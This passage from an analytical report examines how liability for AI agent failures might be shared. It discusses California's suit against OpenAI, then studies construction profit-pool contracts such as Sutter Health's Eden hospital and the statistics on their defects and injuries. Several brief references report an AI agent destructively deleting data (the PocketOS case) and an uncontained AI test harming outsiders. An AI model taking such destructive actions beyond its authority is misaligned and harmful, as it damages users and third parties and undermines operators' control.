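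OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is still at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

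The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court also counted each misleading statement, or each person misled, as a violation. In either case, the court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

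Even if OpenAI and Hugging Face gave up every claim against each other, the state's suit would continue. A victory for the state would not by itself compensate Hugging Face for its loss, because civil penalties go to the government.

### Sharing the loss or placing it on one firm

California argues in its complaint that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued more generally that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the Hugging Face case, that party was almost certainly OpenAI, which ran the test and could have contained it.

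Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this problem with a user, an agent provider and the platform where the agent acts. The provider pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on strangers. It therefore invests too little. Splitting losses can weaken the incentive to invest in the same way. Suppose a precaution costs $40,000 and would prevent an expected loss of $90,000. A firm that bears the whole loss will pay for the precaution. If the law splits the loss equally among three firms, none will pay for it, because each would save only $30,000.

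A shared pool can avoid this by sharing the cost of the precaution as well as the loss. Each firm then pays about $13,000 to save $30,000. But this works only if the firms can agree that the precaution is worth taking and check that it was taken. If the others can't see a firm's effort, that firm still has a reason to do too little.

Zhang and Xu propose certification as a remedy. Platforms would have to admit agents that meet standards on matters such as security, user authorisation and auditing, and could refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the idea but don't estimate any real dispute. The proposal would give resource owners some protection before harm occurs, which the liability rules mostly do not. But it applies to agents working inside a user's account, so it would not have kept a false tip out of a form open to everyone.

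Calabresi's rule is hard to apply because people often cannot tell who was best placed until after the accident, and then they disagree. Mayer Brown recommends matching responsibility to control but concedes that many failures have causes outside any one party's complete control, such as poor company data, undocumented business rules or a change to the model. Reed and colleagues would spread responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft funded that research, and a large supplier gains from keeping primary responsibility with the business that uses the AI, though not from spreading responsibility among firms. Blycha and colleagues warn that making deployers liable without fault would discourage them from using agents unless they had some way to manage the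 exposure. They propose a legal registry of agents to address this.

Courts have so far dealt mainly with simpler cases. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 held Air Canada responsible as the deployer of a chatbot, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplies applicant-screening software, had acted as the agent of the employers using the software. Neither decision divided a loss among several firms.

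Joint and several liability seems the better rule for outsiders. A person injured by an agent cannot see past the accountability horizon and should not have to work out which of four companies made the mistake. Among the firms themselves, putting liability on the party best placed to prevent the loss works well when one of them knew of an easy fix, as Railway did eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Splitting that loss four ways would have weakened Railway's reason to act. The case for sharing is stronger when a fault arises only from the combination of products, because no firm is clearly best placed to prevent it and, without sharing, each can wait for another to look for it.

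## How the Sutter Health agreement pooled profit and waived claims

Many faults in hospitals arise only when different firms' work is combined, as when a duct runs into a beam. Sutter Health, a nonprofit hospital group in northern California, wrote one of the first American contracts that paid firms for the combined result. In the early 2000s it was planning $5.5 billion of construction in California, where earthquake reviews make hospitals slow and risky to build. It first kept ordinary contracts and tried "lean" construction, which adapts methods from Toyota's factories to cut wasted work. Those projects showed promise but fell short, according to *Sutter Health Unlocks the Door to a New Process*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR. Sutter's lawyer, Will Lichtig, therefore wrote a contract to suit the lean methods. Sutter released this Integrated Form of Agreement in early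 2005, and the second version ran to more than 70 pages.

Eden Medical Center in Castro Valley, near San Francisco, best shows how the agreement worked. Healthcare Design's *Risky Business* (2011) puts the project's total budget at $320 million, including $225 million for design and construction. Sutter had set an absolute cap on funding and chose the shared contract mainly to be more certain of the cost.

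### Who signed, and when they joined

Eleven parties signed the Eden agreement: Sutter, the architect (Devenney Group), the general contractor (DPR Construction), three engineering firms, four trade contractors and a firm that specialised in 3D modelling. On most IPD projects, only the owner, the lead designer and the main builder sign, and the other firms with profit at stake come in through subcontracts or "joining agreements" on matching terms. Sutter had planned to do the same, but its project manager, Digby Christian, wanted to talk directly to every firm in the pool and thought that aligning all the subcontracts would be at least as much trouble as collecting more signatures. ENR's *An Unprecedented 11 Partners Propel Integrated Project Delivery* describes the drawbacks of this choice. Every signatory had to bring a lawyer to the talks, which lasted 15 months, and the parties did not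 sign until August 2009.

By then most of them had been on the project for about two years, under a preliminary commitment from late 2007. In *Integrated Project Delivery Agreement*, a guide for lawyers who negotiate such contracts, Howard Ashcraft calls early involvement the most important element of IPD. An owner can arrange early involvement without a shared pool.

### How the parties set the target cost

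Ordinary contracts fix the price once the drawings are complete or nearly complete. IPD contracts fix the target cost much earlier. Ashcraft's reason is that a builder with a money-saving idea has no incentive to share it before the parties set the target, because the idea would just lower the target. If the builder shares it afterwards, it counts as a saving, and the builder keeps part of the saving. Setting the target early therefore encourages builders to share ideas while they are still cheap to adopt.

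At Eden, the team spent two months developing a concept, estimating its cost and planning how to build it. Sutter's board authorised the project after receiving the team's "validation report". According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Hospital achieves success through IPD*, the expected cost rose above the target soon after design began. The project's leaders asked each group of designers and builders for cheaper ways to deliver the same thing, and required anyone proposing a detail to consider its effect on cost and schedule.

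Once the target was set, the Eden agreement allowed change orders to adjust it only if Sutter changed its mind, the law changed, or the builders found a problem underground. Mistakes in the drawings didn't qualify, so the cost of fixing them came out of everyone's profit.

The target is also the arrangement's weak point, because the firms gain from a high target and the owner gains from a low one. In *Transforming project delivery*, Ashcraft (2022) surveyed people who had worked on IPD projects, many of them connected with his own law firm's clients. Of the 36 projects with reported profit pool results, the pool grew on 31, shrank on three and disappeared on two. Either good work or generous targets would produce that pattern. On average, respondents rated their targets as about right, but this is weak evidence that the targets weren't too generous because many respondents had helped set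 them.

### Open accounts and profit at risk

Sutter reimbursed each Eden firm's costs based on audits. IPD contracts generally set no upper limit on reimbursement. Ashcraft defends this by arguing that a fixed price doesn't remove the risk of overruns. Each firm adds a reserve to its price, subcontractors add their own, and they still claim extra money when something goes wrong. O'Connor (2009), in *Integrated Project Delivery*, cites a Canadian study in which contractors added an estimated 8 to 20% to cover five common clauses that shifted risk onto them.

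Paying costs without profit works only if the accounts separate the two. Designers usually include profit in their hourly rates. A firm that normally bills three times an employee's pay might agree to bill two and a half times and treat the difference as profit at risk. Builders sometimes charge a standard rate for a "senior estimator" but send someone who is paid less, which puts profit back into the costs. Ashcraft therefore recommends auditing the rates, at least at the start.

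Each firm's profit is a fixed sum that doesn't grow with the hours it works. This lets the team move work to whoever can do it most cheaply. If one contractor can install the hangers for all the pipes, ducts and cables, the others can give up that work without losing profit. Christian had to explain to Eden's partners, who found it odd, that a firm could earn more even if its own costs rose, as long as the project's total cost fell.

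Sutter paid half of the profit pool as the project passed agreed milestones, with designers typically receiving their share earlier than builders. It held the other half until completion. The budget included a contingency, a reserve for surprises. If the project overspent the contingency, the firms' profits covered the excess, and the firms had to return profit already paid if necessary. They shared any unspent contingency equally with Sutter. Because the final payment was tied to completion, a latent defect that appeared two years later would apparently not have reduced it.

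### The formula, with numbers

In the simplest version of the arrangement, a firm's final profit is:

**agreed profit + the firm's share × (target cost − actual cost)**

A firm's final profit cannot fall below zero if the contract limits its loss to its agreed profit. Suppose five firms agree on a target cost of $50 million, excluding profit, and a total profit of $5 million. The air-conditioning contractor has a 20% share, so its agreed profit is $1 million.

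| Outcome | Actual cost | Contractor's profit | All firms' profit | Owner pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving of $2 million | $48 million | $1.4 million | $7 million | $55 million |
| Overrun of $3 million | $53 million | $400,000 | $2 million | $55 million |
| Overrun of $7 million | $57 million | Zero | Zero | $57 million |

The contractor's share of the $7 million overrun is $1.4 million, but the contractor has only $1 million at risk. The pool covers $5 million and the owner pays the other $2 million.

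In this simple version the owner gets none of the savings, so real contracts usually give the owner a share. If the owner took half of the $2 million saving, the contractor would earn $1.2 million and the owner would pay $54 million. Other contracts use a sliding scale. In a worked example from *Demystifying the Integrated Project Delivery Model*, by the consultant John Zachara, the firms receive 35% of the first $100,000 saved, 50% of the second $100,000 and 65% of the next $300,000.

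According to ENR's *Integrated Project Delivery Can Work Well But Is Still No Utopia* (2015), profit pools are typically 8 to 12% of the target cost. The owner therefore usually pays for overruns beyond about 10% of the target cost.

### Who decides

Eden's "core group" met every two weeks to deal with strategy, schedule and risk. The owner's side had two members, and DPR and Devenney had one each. The other members were a plumbing contractor who also represented two other trades and a mechanical engineer who also represented the other two engineering firms. The group decided by consensus, but Sutter could make the final decision if members disagreed, unlike the owner in an alliance.

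Ashcraft objects that an owner's casting vote undermines joint management if the owner isn't committed to it. His own contract form sends a deadlock to senior managers, who vote by majority. The owner can overrule them, but the designer or builder may then dispute the order and perhaps win an adjustment to the target. Under either system, smaller firms can lose out by having profit at stake but no seat in the group, which Zachara calls "taxation without representation".

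### What the parties gave up

The usual IPD waiver of claims makes exceptions only for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct. Ashcraft gives three main reasons for the waiver. People share information more freely when it can't become evidence against them, they are more willing to suggest new ideas when they have less to fear from failure, and firms no longer need to price in the risk of a lawsuit.

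Sutter's form did not go that far. Lichtig told the journalist Nadine Post (2010), in *Integrated-Project-Delivery Boosters Ignore Many Flashing Red Lights*, that it limited the firms' liability to each other but still allowed claims for conduct below the standard of care, the level of skill expected of a competent professional. Eden's parties had signed nine months earlier, so their agreement probably had the same exception. A designer could admit an ordinary slip with little to fear, but could still face a claim after admitting an error that no competent designer would make, which is the kind people are most tempted to hide.

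Other standard forms treated claims differently. The American Institute of Architects published one contract that waives claims with a short list of exceptions. Under another of its contracts, the firms form a separate company for the project, which effectively eliminates claims between them. ConsensusDocs 300, a form backed by contractors' and owners' associations, offered something like a waiver as an option and kept a traditional indemnity for injuries and property damage.

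### Removing a firm

Sutter's form required the parties to work together "in the spirit of full cooperation, collaboration and mutual respect". Lichtig called this "happy" language, but it gave the other parties grounds to remove a firm that ignored it. Removal from a project whose client still had billions to spend could hurt a reputable firm more than a reduced profit.

At Eden the core group took a milder step. Early in the project the design team lacked what Christian called "engagement", so the group got Devenney's principal, James Mobley, to strengthen the team. Christian, who had insisted on eleven signatures, nevertheless concluded, "I do not believe the at-risk contract drives behavior in the design room." Shared profit may matter to the head of a firm but mean very little to an employee drawing pipes, who has no share in it.

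### How Eden turned out

Eden opened on 1 December 2012. ENR's *California Hospital a Success Story for Integrated Project Delivery 'on Steroids'* cites DPR as saying that the team finished six weeks early and within the $320 million budget, and that no party made a claim. The firms received 80% of the profit they had expected.

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's account, by two DPR employees and an engineer from another firm, says the hospital was delivered "for the target cost" and does not mention the missing fifth of the profit. The two versions are probably consistent, because under the contract profit covered any overspending once the contingency was gone. Sutter could therefore stay within its budget while the firms absorbed the excess. If Eden's pool was a typical size, a fifth of it would be roughly $4 million to $5 million.

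The construction figures also look good. At 70% completion, ENR reported 333 formal requests for information, the written questions that builders send designers, against about 3,000 on a comparable hospital. The project had 26 change orders, all from the owner, where DPR would have expected about 400. But the comparison figures are DPR's own, and the number of written questions may be low partly because the designers and builders shared an office and could ask each other in person. Consulting-Specifying Engineer reported that inspectors passed 97% of the work at the first attempt, but it gave no figure for other hospitals.

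The most useful account comes from Chris Murray, a supervisor at the state agency that reviews hospital construction, because his agency had no profit at stake. He saw fewer and smaller change orders than usual, and less rework. This is good evidence that Eden went well, but weaker evidence that the pool was the reason, because other factors may also explain the result. DPR had already finished 20 projects for Sutter, the builders joined during design, and one of the trade partners gave Christian much of the credit.

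### Holmström's free-rider objection

In his 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström studied a group whose members produce one joint result, divide all of it among themselves and cannot observe each other's effort. He proved that no way of dividing the result will get everyone to make the effort that would be best for the group. To make that effort, each member would have to receive a full dollar for every dollar it adds, and the group can't pay everyone that much out of what it produces. If five members share equally, each receives 20 cents of every dollar added by their own extra work, but does all of that work.

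Suppose the air-conditioning contractor could save the project $300,000 by spending $100,000 on checking its ducts against the steel drawings. The project would be $200,000 better off. But if the contractor pays for the checks itself, it loses $40,000, because it receives only 20% of the saving, or $60,000. It will leave the ducts unchecked and hope that another firm finds any clash with the steel.

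If the checks instead count as a direct cost of the project, the owner reimburses the $100,000 and the actual cost still falls by $200,000. The contractor gains 20% of that reduction, or $40,000.

If a check costs *c* and saves *b*, a firm with share *s* that pays for the check out of its own funds gains *s* × *b* − *c*. With a 20% share, it will only make checks that save more than five times what they cost. A firm that is reimbursed gains *s* × (*b* − *c*), which is positive whenever the check saves more than it costs, however small the firm's share. Even if the owner kept half of all savings, the contractor would still gain $20,000 from the duct checks.

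Reimbursement also lets an IPD team spend money early to save more later. Ballard, Dilsworth and colleagues, in *How to Make Shared Risk and Reward Sustainable*, studied a hospital project whose team spent $200,000 redesigning the foundation piles and saved over $1 million.

Reimbursing costs doesn't answer the whole objection, because a firm can only recover costs it can bill. An auditor can confirm that an engineer spent 40 hours checking drawings, but not that the engineer concentrated. A firm that puts its best engineer on the shared project recovers the salary, but loses the profit that engineer could have earned elsewhere. Nor can anyone bill for the embarrassment of admitting a mistake. Unpaid overtime is also hard to bill fairly. Ashcraft notes that extra hours from salaried staff may cost the firm nothing, so billing them creates hidden profit, while leaving them out gives the project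 free work. For these kinds of effort, the contractor again gets only 20 cents on the dollar.

The same division would apply to an AI agent. A firm could easily bill for the afternoon of testing that could have revealed the Railway token at PocketOS, but other firms would find it much harder to see, let alone reimburse, the care Anthropic's researchers took in training Claude to stop before a deletion.

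Reimbursement also makes waste cheaper for the contractor. If the contractor adds $100,000 of unnecessary labour, the owner repays it and the contractor's profit falls by only $20,000. If its billing rates contain more than $20,000 of hidden profit, the contractor makes money on the waste. Mobley, whose firm had completed six IPD hospitals by 2015, complained to ENR that collaboration too often broke down during construction and "we watch our profits turn into revenue for the contractors". Some contracts had also put all of the architect's profit at risk but not all of the contractor's. Mobley still supported IPD, but three of those projects had earned his firm no profit.

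Holmström proposed having an outsider pay everyone the full reward if the group reaches the best achievable result, and very little if it doesn't. A member whose slacking makes the group fall short then loses most of that reward. An owner could try this, but would need to know the best achievable cost in advance, and a wet winter could wipe out the profit of firms that had done everything right. Sutter's partners instead lost profit gradually, which is fairer but doesn't solve the free-rider problem.

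Small teams and the prospect of repeat work can also reduce free-riding. Ashcraft, who acknowledges the risk of "social loafing" in badly run teams, recommends groups of five to nine people, with each group responsible for the cost of one part of the building. An idle member is probably easier to notice in a group that small. Sutter also tends to rehire firms it has been happy with, so a firm that does too little on one project may not be hired for the next. Holmström's basic model leaves out this incentive because it covers only a single joint effort.

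### When the pool is empty

Once an overrun has used up the pool, the formula gives firms no incentive to reduce costs. If the contractor saved $1 million on the $57 million project in the last row of the table, the overrun would fall to $6 million, but the pool would still be empty. The contractor would still earn no profit, and only the owner would benefit. The owner would reimburse the contractor for a duct check, but no firm in the pool would have a financial reason to suggest one. If the firms have also waived their claims, their main remaining incentives are reputation and future work.

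The hospital project studied by Ballard and colleagues finished 6.4% over budget and lost its entire profit pool, so none of the twelve firms in the pool earned a profit. Ballard and colleagues don't name the project, but it was probably Sutter's Alta Bates pavilion, which had the same floor area and number of partners. When the firms signed the agreement, the expected cost was about $21 million above the target. The team had narrowed the gap only in its estimates, for example by removing $10 million in the hope that detailed computer modelling would make the builders more productive. The researchers found no analysis to support this, and productivity did not improve. They suspect that the firms wanted to save the project or stay in the client's favour, so the prospect of future work may have encouraged the firms to underestimate costs as well as to behave well.

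The worst delays came from the outer walls, which took over a year instead of about six months. The company responsible for them had not signed the shared agreement, and its incentives conflicted with those of the firms that had. Among the firms that signed, joint management lapsed during construction. This hid some contractors' productivity problems, and the team realised late how large the overrun would be. The firms had a financial incentive to expose those problems while there was still profit to save, but this incentive could not ensure that they looked for them, and they had no reliable system for measuring productivity.

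Ballard and colleagues, most of whom worked for firms that take part in IPD projects, counted 26 completed ones at their companies, four of which had missed their cost targets and paid no profit. They worried that experienced firms would stop signing if the odds stayed that bad, and advised owners not to push for targets the firms could reach only with luck.

### The critics of 2010 and the drafters' replies

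When Post interviewed architects, engineers, builders and lawyers in 2010, Eden was still under construction and IPD had many enthusiasts but few finished buildings. Michael De Chiara, a New York construction lawyer, dismissed the promises of cooperation as "naive and illusory". The drafters mostly agreed with him about the wording. Ashcraft writes that such language will not survive serious difficulties, and may even lead people to think a contract is more collaborative than it is. He relies instead on the financial terms and joint decisions. Lichtig defended the language on the grounds that it helps the team remove a bad partner. That is a fair point, but a court would find "mutual respect" hard to measure, which leaves a removed firm plenty of room to dispute its removal.

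Insurance was a more serious problem. Liability insurers traditionally paid when one party made a claim and another was at fault. David Hatem, a lawyer for design professionals, warned that a promise not to sue could leave this insurance "dysfunctional and inoperative". Lichtig had kept some claims in Sutter's form for this reason, since he thought it was a big mistake for an owner to lose access to the insurance. But Hatem thought that allowing any claims defeated the purpose of the waiver, because it gave the parties a reason to make them. Both had a point, because in 2010 a drafter had to choose between open discussion of mistakes and reliable insurance. Insurers later began selling policies that covered whole project teams.

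Hatem's fear of renewed claims has not come true so far, at least in the cases Ashcraft knows. Of the more than 150 IPD projects Ashcraft had structured by 2022, only one had led to formal dispute proceedings. He is not impartial, and some of those contracts left the parties little to sue over, but one dispute is still very few for an industry where disputes are common.

Many of Post's interviewees doubted that collaboration needed a special contract. Robert Hazleton of the steel contractor Herrick said firms could work closely together without taking responsibility for each other's mistakes. Derek Cunz of Mortenson Construction said his company had already done so under construction management at risk and design-build, by choosing the team early and sharing a digital model of the building. He recommended keeping the ordinary contracts and adding an umbrella agreement on working methods and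 incentives.

DPR's Eric Lamb later gave the standard reply that other contracts provide no way to enforce collaborative behaviour. Sutter's disappointing early experience with lean methods under ordinary contracts supports this view, but a hospital project in Jefferson City, Missouri, is evidence for the critics. Its owner kept a conventional construction-management-at-risk contract and attached a charter of lean and collaborative practices. The hospital opened two months early and $3 million under budget, and the project did better than the same contractor's IPD projects, which the contractor also considered successes.

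## Defects and injuries in American projects with and without multiparty contracts

Eden and Jefferson City are single hospitals, and each went well under a different kind of contract. Finding out whether multiparty contracts usually reduce defects or injuries requires comparing many projects. *Quantifying Performance for the Integrated Project Delivery System* (El Asmar, Hanna and Loh, 2013) makes the most detailed American comparison, using data on 35 projects completed between 2005 and 2012. Builders described 12 of these as IPD. About half of the 35 were healthcare buildings and a quarter were university laboratories. The projects were mostly in the Midwest and California and cost between $5 million and about $400 million.

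The paper concludes that IPD delivers better buildings faster, at no significant extra cost. Its figures support a narrower claim.

### The 31 measures

The researchers looked for companies that had completed IPD projects and asked each for data on those projects and on projects of similar type, size and location that used other methods. They then went through a 13-page questionnaire with the builders' project managers, which took up to two days per project. They chose builders because builders hold most of the figures on cost, time and changes.

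The dissertation behind the paper, *Modeling and Benchmarking Performance for the Integrated Project Delivery (IPD) System* (El Asmar, 2012), shows that only eight of the 12 IPD projects had a multiparty contract. El Asmar called the other four "IPD-ish" and left them out of the tests. The paper therefore compares at most eight IPD projects with 23 others, and fewer where builders had no data.

The table gives each group's median for ten of the 31 measures. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups really performed alike. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

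| Measure | IPD | Other methods | Projects compared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to process a change order | 1 week | 4 weeks | 8 and 23 | 0.0003 |
| Requests for information per $1 million | 1.81 | 9.61 | 7 and 21 | 0.0006 |
| Deficiency issues per $1 million | 0.2 | 1.4 | 8 and 13 | 0.001 |
| Punch-list items per $1 million | 8.98 | 32.39 | 6 and 22 | 0.013 |
| Warranty costs | Band 1 | Band 1 | 7 and 18 | 0.040 |
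| Lost-time injuries | 0 | 0 | 8 and 23 | 0.083 |
| Rework | Band 1 | Band 1 | 8 and 22 | 0.173 |
| Latent defects | Band 1 | Band 1 | 7 and 17 | 0.442 |
| Cost growth | 3.0% | 3.1% | 7 and 23 | 0.471 |
| Recordable injuries, adjusted for project cost | 4.2 | 4.8 | 8 and 23 | 0.491 |

Deficiency issues are problems during construction, such as a failed inspection or a breach of the building code. A punch list records the unfinished or faulty items that remain when a building is substantially complete. Warranty costs cover repairs in the first year of use, and latent defects are defects that cost money after the first year. The study grouped warranty and latent defect costs into bands, where band 0 means no cost and band 1 means up to 0.5% of the construction cost.

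IPD did significantly better on 14 of the 31 measures, and some of the gaps are large. On a $100 million hospital, the medians would mean about 20 deficiency issues instead of 140, and about 900 punch-list items instead of 3,200. (One passage in the paper swaps the two medians for requests for information. The dissertation's figures confirm that IPD had fewer.)

### One-sided tests and 31 chances to find something

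El Asmar and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction, and justified this by citing earlier studies in which more integrated methods did better. But an owner choosing a contract also needs to know if IPD might do worse. A two-sided test checks for both, and using it here would double the p-values. Eight of the 14 results would then stay below 0.05, while those for warranty costs, the quality of building systems and overall speed of delivery would not.

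According to the output in the dissertation's appendix, the p-values for rework, latent defects and cost growth come from tests of whether IPD was *worse* rather than better. The 0.173 for rework is therefore very weak evidence against IPD. The average IPD project scored 1.5 on the rework scale, compared with 1.1 for the others.

Running 31 tests also makes at least one false positive more likely. Even if IPD made no difference to anything, each test would have a 5% chance of producing a significant result, and 31 independent tests would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0016.

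Only faster change orders, fewer requests for information and fewer deficiency issues pass the strict Bonferroni correction. With two-sided tests, deficiency issues also fail, with a p-value of about 0.0026. The two remaining results measure how much paperwork a project generates and how quickly the team processes it. A less strict correction, which tolerates a small share of false positives, would keep all three results and add the cost of punch-list items.

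Chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 31, so 14 is a lot, even allowing for overlap between the measures. The two groups of projects probably differed, but it is less clear that they differed in the number of defects, or that the contract was the reason.

The paper also reports that none of the eight IPD projects had a legal claim, while three of the 23 others did. This is weak evidence for the waivers, because even if IPD projects had the same rate of claims as the others, a group of eight would have none about a third of the time.

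### Injuries

Nobody died on any of the projects. Recordable injuries, which are roughly those that need more than first aid, were about equally common in both groups. For projects that reported working hours, the median was 1.56 per 200,000 hours under IPD and 1.63 under other methods. (That is about what 100 people work in a year.)

The IPD projects had fewer lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work) on average, but at least half of the projects in each group had none, so the averages depend heavily on a few bad projects. A test that compares averages gives a p-value of 0.011. The researchers instead reported a test that ranks the projects, which suits such lopsided data better and gives 0.083. When they measured lost-time injuries against hours worked rather than project cost, the ranking test gave 0.34.

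El Asmar adds that the difference was significant when only half the data had been collected. Early results from small samples often lose significance as more data are added. Eight IPD projects are too few to show whether a contract raises or lowers the rate of something as rare as a serious injury.

### Three reasons for a low defect count

At Eden, designers and builders shared an office and could ask each other questions in person, which can reduce the number of defects recorded. If two people settle a clash between a duct and a beam in conversation and write nothing down, their project will have fewer recorded defects than a conventional one with equally bad drawings.

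A low defect count could mean that the firms made fewer mistakes, caught them earlier, or recorded fewer of them. The contract affects all three. A builder needs a written record of every fault in the drawings if it may have to make a claim, but not if it has waived most claims. Punch list counts may also depend on the contract, because architects often help to draw up the list, and an architect who shares in the profit pool may be waiting for the same final payment as the builder.

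Other measures can help tell the explanations apart, because each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Measure | Fewer mistakes | Earlier discovery | Less recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deficiencies during construction | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Faults found during design | Fall or stay level | Rise | Stay level |
| True cost of rework | Falls | Falls | Stays level |
| Faults found by an outside inspector in finished work | Fall | Fall | Stay level |
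| Warranty costs and latent defects | Fall | Fall | Stay level or rise |

El Asmar and colleagues have data for only some of these rows. Projects with multiparty contracts recorded deficiencies at a seventh of the level on other projects. Rework was no lower, and latent defects showed no difference. Warranty costs were lower, but the difference is not statistically significant if its p-value is doubled or corrected for the number of tests. If workmanship had been seven times better, rework should have been lower too. The gap in deficiencies looks more like a result of less recording, perhaps combined with early discovery of faults that were cheap to fix.

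That reading is tentative, because the measures of rework and latent defects are crude. Each cost was recorded only as a broad band, and no more than eight IPD projects supplied figures. Some of the buildings had opened shortly before the survey, so defects had little time to appear. Rework may also be easier to see under IPD, since the owner reimburses and audits the cost, whereas a fixed-price builder pays for its own mistakes and may not count them. (Even shared contracts can hide rework, as the Barwon Water Alliance in Australia found.)

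The researchers asked how often people used phone calls or emails instead of a formal request for information and found no significant difference between the two groups of projects, which makes the drop in formal requests more credible. They did not check for informal fixes of deficiency issues, and the test for those issues is missing ten of the 23 comparison projects.

An owner could find out whether fewer recorded faults mean better work by paying an outside inspector to open the same number of randomly chosen ceilings in each building. Suppose the inspector finds 50 faults in a conventional hospital, where the builder had recorded 30 of them, and 20 in an IPD hospital, where the team had recorded five. The IPD hospital has 60% fewer faults, but its team recorded only a quarter of them, compared with 60% at the conventional hospital. Someone who compared only the records would conclude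 that IPD had cut faults by more than 80%.

### Who picked the projects

The builders chose their own comparison projects. A company asked for a hospital similar to its IPD hospital might offer one that had gone badly, without meaning to mislead, because it remembers the contrast. Builders also had a reason to favor IPD, since their median overhead and profit was 5 to 10% on IPD projects and under 5% on the others. The researchers tried to include every available IPD project, which limits cherry-picking of IPD projects but not of comparison projects. Some companies regarded IPD as a trade secret and were reluctant to share data.

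Owners also choose their builders. All but one of the IPD builders got the job through negotiation, compared with about two thirds of builders in the whole sample. An owner that negotiates can pick a firm it already trusts, and the firm may send its best people to a project it hopes to show future clients. Either practice could reduce defects under any contract.

The study is also a poor test of pooled profit, because it defines IPD by the multiparty contract and the very early involvement of the main firms. Profit sharing is common under that definition but not required. Only about two thirds of the IPD projects had incentive clauses, which typically divided savings, profit or unspent contingency, and some conventional projects had them too.

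In the dissertation, El Asmar partly separates the effects of individual features by combining the measures into an overall score for each project and testing each feature against it. Projects with incentive clauses scored much higher (p < 0.001). The result for liability waivers was weaker (p = 0.077). The incentive result is the study's best evidence for sharing rewards, but about a third of the score consists of customer relations and the builder's profit. A clause that pays the builder a bonus therefore raises the score directly, even if the building is no better.

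Among the other features, how openly the firms shared their costs accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, and how well the builder got on with the rest of the team accounted for 39%. These percentages overlap because projects with open accounts also tended to have early involvement and friendly teams, so with 35 projects it is hard to say which feature mattered.

### Early involvement without a shared pool

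Grouping three conventional methods together hides a useful comparison. Two of them, construction management at risk and design-build, also involve the builder during design but usually have no shared profit pool. If early involvement accounts for most of IPD's advantage, these two methods should perform almost as well as IPD.

Ibrahim and Hanna (2019), in *Comparative Analysis of Project Performance Between Different Project Delivery Systems*, tested all four methods separately on 109 projects, 17% of them IPD. They used eight measures:

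- growth in cost and growth in schedule
- punch-list items and the quality of building systems
- the number of requests for information and the time taken to answer them
- the total amount of change and the time taken to process a change order

IPD outperformed design-bid-build on all eight measures. It outperformed construction management at risk on only two, with fewer requests for information and faster change orders. It also outperformed design-build on only two, the quality of building systems and the speed of change orders. Design-bid-build also did worse than design-build on six measures and worse than construction management at risk on five.

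Projects therefore seem able to get most of IPD's measured advantage over design-bid-build without a multiparty contract. The p-values comparing IPD with the two other early-involvement methods, construction management at risk and design-build, were all above 0.5 for cost growth, schedule growth, total change and the time taken to answer questions. IPD was also not significantly better than either method on punch-list items, the study's only direct measure of faults (p = 0.155 against construction management at risk and p = 0.815 against design-build).

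The pool may still add something, since a modest benefit could easily go undetected among fewer than 20 IPD projects. The remaining advantages can't be attributed entirely to the pool, because IPD also brings builders in even earlier than design-build does. El Asmar and colleagues put the builder's arrival at about 20% of the way through design in design-build and at the very start of design in IPD.

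The contract probably matters most for change orders, which IPD projects processed significantly faster than projects using any of the three other methods. El Asmar and colleagues credit the core group, which meets weekly and can approve changes on the spot. The shared pool also leaves the firms less to argue about. Faster decisions are valuable, but they don't necessarily mean fewer defects.

The result for the quality of building systems is harder to interpret. Respondents rated each system from 1 to 5, and in the earlier study that scale ran from "economy" to "high efficiency premium". A hospital with an expensive air conditioning system would score well on such a scale even if the installers left faults in the system.

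For the travel agency's booking agent, early involvement would mean that OpenAI and HubSpot jointly test the model and its power to delete records before launch. They could agree to this under ordinary contracts, without pooled profit or a waiver. The construction evidence supports trying joint testing first.

Ibrahim and Hanna did not report injuries, rework or latent defects. They argue that their results reflect the delivery method alone, because the four groups were similar in project type and other characteristics. That goes too far, because two owners can each build a $150 million hospital and still differ in experience or in how carefully they choose a builder.

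### Weaker results elsewhere

A smaller study suggests that the defect findings may not be robust. *Benchmark Performance Metrics for Integrated Project Delivery* (Hanna, 2016) found that IPD and near-IPD projects together had fewer requests for information and faster change orders than other projects, and did more for the builder's image and prospects of repeat business. It does not report an advantage in quality or safety. Awad Hanna worked on this study and both larger ones, and the 2019 study reused the 2013 questionnaire, so the three studies are not independent checks on each other.

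An earlier study, *Last Planner and Integrated Project Delivery* (Cho and Ballard, 2011), surveyed projects known to use Last Planner, a lean method of planning work so that it flows steadily from one crew to the next. Across 49 projects, those with IPD did not differ significantly from the rest in how much they reduced cost and time, but projects that applied Last Planner more thoroughly performed better.

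Cho and Ballard warn that their sample and data were limited. El Asmar and colleagues add a fair objection, which is that an owner may spend any savings on a better building, so that they never show up in the final cost. But comparing lean projects with other lean projects has an advantage, because it removes some of the difference in working methods that usually comes with IPD. With that difference reduced, the benefit of IPD was too small to detect. (Studies of Australian alliances also looked mainly at cost.)

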